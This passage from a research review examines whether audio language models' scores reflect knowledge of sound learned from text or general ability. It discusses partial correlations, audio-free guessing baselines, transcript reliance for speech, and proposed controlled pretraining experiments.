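A better-trained model will probably know more about sound, reason better and follow instructions more reliably, and any of these could raise its score with audio. The researchers' own results tend to support this explanation. Scores on the three text-only tests correlated at about 0.94 with one another, and no family of models was unusually strong in a particular category. They infer that AKB-2000 reflects general language-modelling capability.

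The standard way to separate the two explanations is a partial correlation, which estimates how closely two scores would be related among models with the same general ability. If A is the AKB-2000 score, B the score with audio and G a score on an unrelated test, such as one on law or chemistry, then

r_AB·G = (r_AB − r_AG · r_BG) / √((1 − r_AG²)(1 − r_BG²))

If r_AB is 0.75, as it is for MMAU, and the unrelated test correlates at 0.9 with AKB-2000 and at 0.8 with the audio score, the partial correlation would be only 0.11. The 0.9 and 0.8 are hypothetical, because the researchers did not include an unrelated test. Nobody appears to have published this comparison for sound, and eight models would be too few to estimate it well.

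Pretrained weights can help with audio even when they contain no knowledge of sound. *Large Language Models Implicitly Learn to See and Hear Just By Reading* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned text model can classify audio directly from patches, without an audio encoder. It also describes earlier work in which a network trained only on photographs adapted well to spectrograms. Photographs contain no information about sound, so that network must have transferred a more general skill at finding patterns, and a text model may do the same.

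Two other studies from 2026 are relevant, although neither controls for general ability. In *Alignment Is All You Need*, Zhou, Shao and colleagues (2026) also froze the language model and the encoder and trained a small connector. Replacing Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen3-8B barely changed the MMAU score (61.2% and 60.6%). These two models have similar AKB-2000 scores, so both explanations predict that result. The choice of audio encoder mattered a great deal, as it did in Ngo and Kim's experiment. Scores ranged from 55.1% to 68.2% across encoders, and the encoder with the highest score had been trained on AudioSet's labels.

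Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RAIL*, tested 26 finished audio models on separate sets of questions for knowledge and auditory processing. The models averaged 56.2% on knowledge that a sound brings to mind, such as what a machine does, and 43.8% on auditory processing, such as telling overlapping phonemes apart. People outperformed all the models on auditory processing. The two scores correlated at 0.53 across models, but this can't show that one ability improves the other, because the models differ in their encoders, training data and backbones.

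### Correct answers without the recording

Some of the advantage of a better backbone may not involve the audio. Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, gave eight audio language models the questions from MMAU and MMAR without the clips. Average accuracy fell from 68.6% to 44.6% on MMAU and from 56.5% to 34.2% on MMAR. They describe this as keeping 65% and 60% of the full score, but guessing alone would keep a good part of that. It is fairer to count only the points above the 25% expected from guessing, of which the models kept 45% on MMAU and 29% on MMAR.

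Foo and colleagues also tested the original text-only backbones. On MMAU without audio, Qwen2.5-7B scored 45.5% and Llama-3.1-8B scored 28.4%. That 17-point gap is larger than the ten-point gap between the same models once they were connected to audio, so better guessing could explain the entire ten-point gap. On MMAR, however, Qwen2.5-7B led by nine points without audio, but the connected versions scored about the same, so an advantage in guessing doesn't always carry over.

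A model can use knowledge of sound to guess, as with the animal questions in AuditoryBench++. MMAU includes a question about the source of a "moo" sound, and a model can answer "cow" from what it has read. That knowledge raises its score without helping it interpret the recording.

The format of the questions matters too. In *What Does LALM Post-training Learn?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave audio language models further training on multiple-choice questions about sound. The largest gain was in Qwen2-Audio's MMAU score, which rose by 14.8 points, but it still rose by 11.2 points when silence replaced every test clip. Part of the gain came from learning to choose one of the listed options, as answers outside the list fell from 17.2% to 7.6%.

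The eight connected backbones did not have this training, but they may already have differed in their ability to answer such questions. A simple check would be to run them again with silence in place of the recording and subtract that score from the score with audio. If AKB-2000 scores predicted the difference, knowledge from text would be helping the models use the recording. If they predicted only the score with silence, the original correlation would mostly reflect better guessing.

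### Speech, music and other sounds

For speech, the score from descriptions correlated at 0.81 with the score from audio. The correlations were weaker for music and other sounds, especially on MMAR. The researchers attribute this to the connector's training data, in which they say speech was by far the best represented. That may explain the result for music, which had 144 hours of training data against 404 for speech, but it is less convincing for other sounds, which had 329 hours.

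Another explanation is that many questions about speech depend only on the words. When the researchers replaced Gemini's descriptions with plain Whisper transcripts, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.0% on MMAU's speech questions, compared with 77.5% with the full descriptions. On questions about non-speech sounds, its score dropped from 68.8% to 52.6%.

*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It compares speech models with pipelines that transcribe the speech and pass the text to the same backbone. When sorting spoken news items by topic, the speech model Ultravox and its matching pipeline almost always agreed, and when both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. Billa also found words from the transcript in speech models' hidden states, and erasure experiments indicated that the models needed this information to do the tasks.

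In such cases, a backbone that reads better will make a better speech model even if it has no knowledge of sound. The 2025 connector made it even easier to rely on reading, because it could add a Whisper transcript to the input whenever a clip contained speech. The strongest link in the backbone comparison is therefore for speech recordings, where knowledge of sound may matter least.

### Changing what the model reads

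The clearest test of whether text about sound helps would be to change only the text. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this for images in more than 100 experiments. In one set, they trained 16 language models of the same size, each on the same amount of text from a single source, such as code, literature or writing about food. They then connected each model to an image encoder and trained all of them on images in the same way.

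Visual reasoning came mainly from text that involves reasoning, such as code, mathematics and academic writing, and kept improving as the share of such text grew. Text describing the visual world was also crucial, but a small amount provided most of the benefit. Perception depended more on the image encoder and on later training with images. If sound works the same way, much of a good backbone's advantage comes from general reasoning, and descriptions of sound add a more specific benefit that soon levels off.

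No equivalent experiment for sound seems to exist. One could train two otherwise identical language models, replacing passages about sound in one model's training text with other writing of similar difficulty. Both models would then get the same audio encoder and, separately, the same image encoder. The replies used to train the connectors would have to come from the same source for both models. In the backbone comparison, each model generated its own replies, so a model with more knowledge of sound may have had better training data. If replacing the passages lowered scores on recordings but not on images, general ability could not explain the difference.
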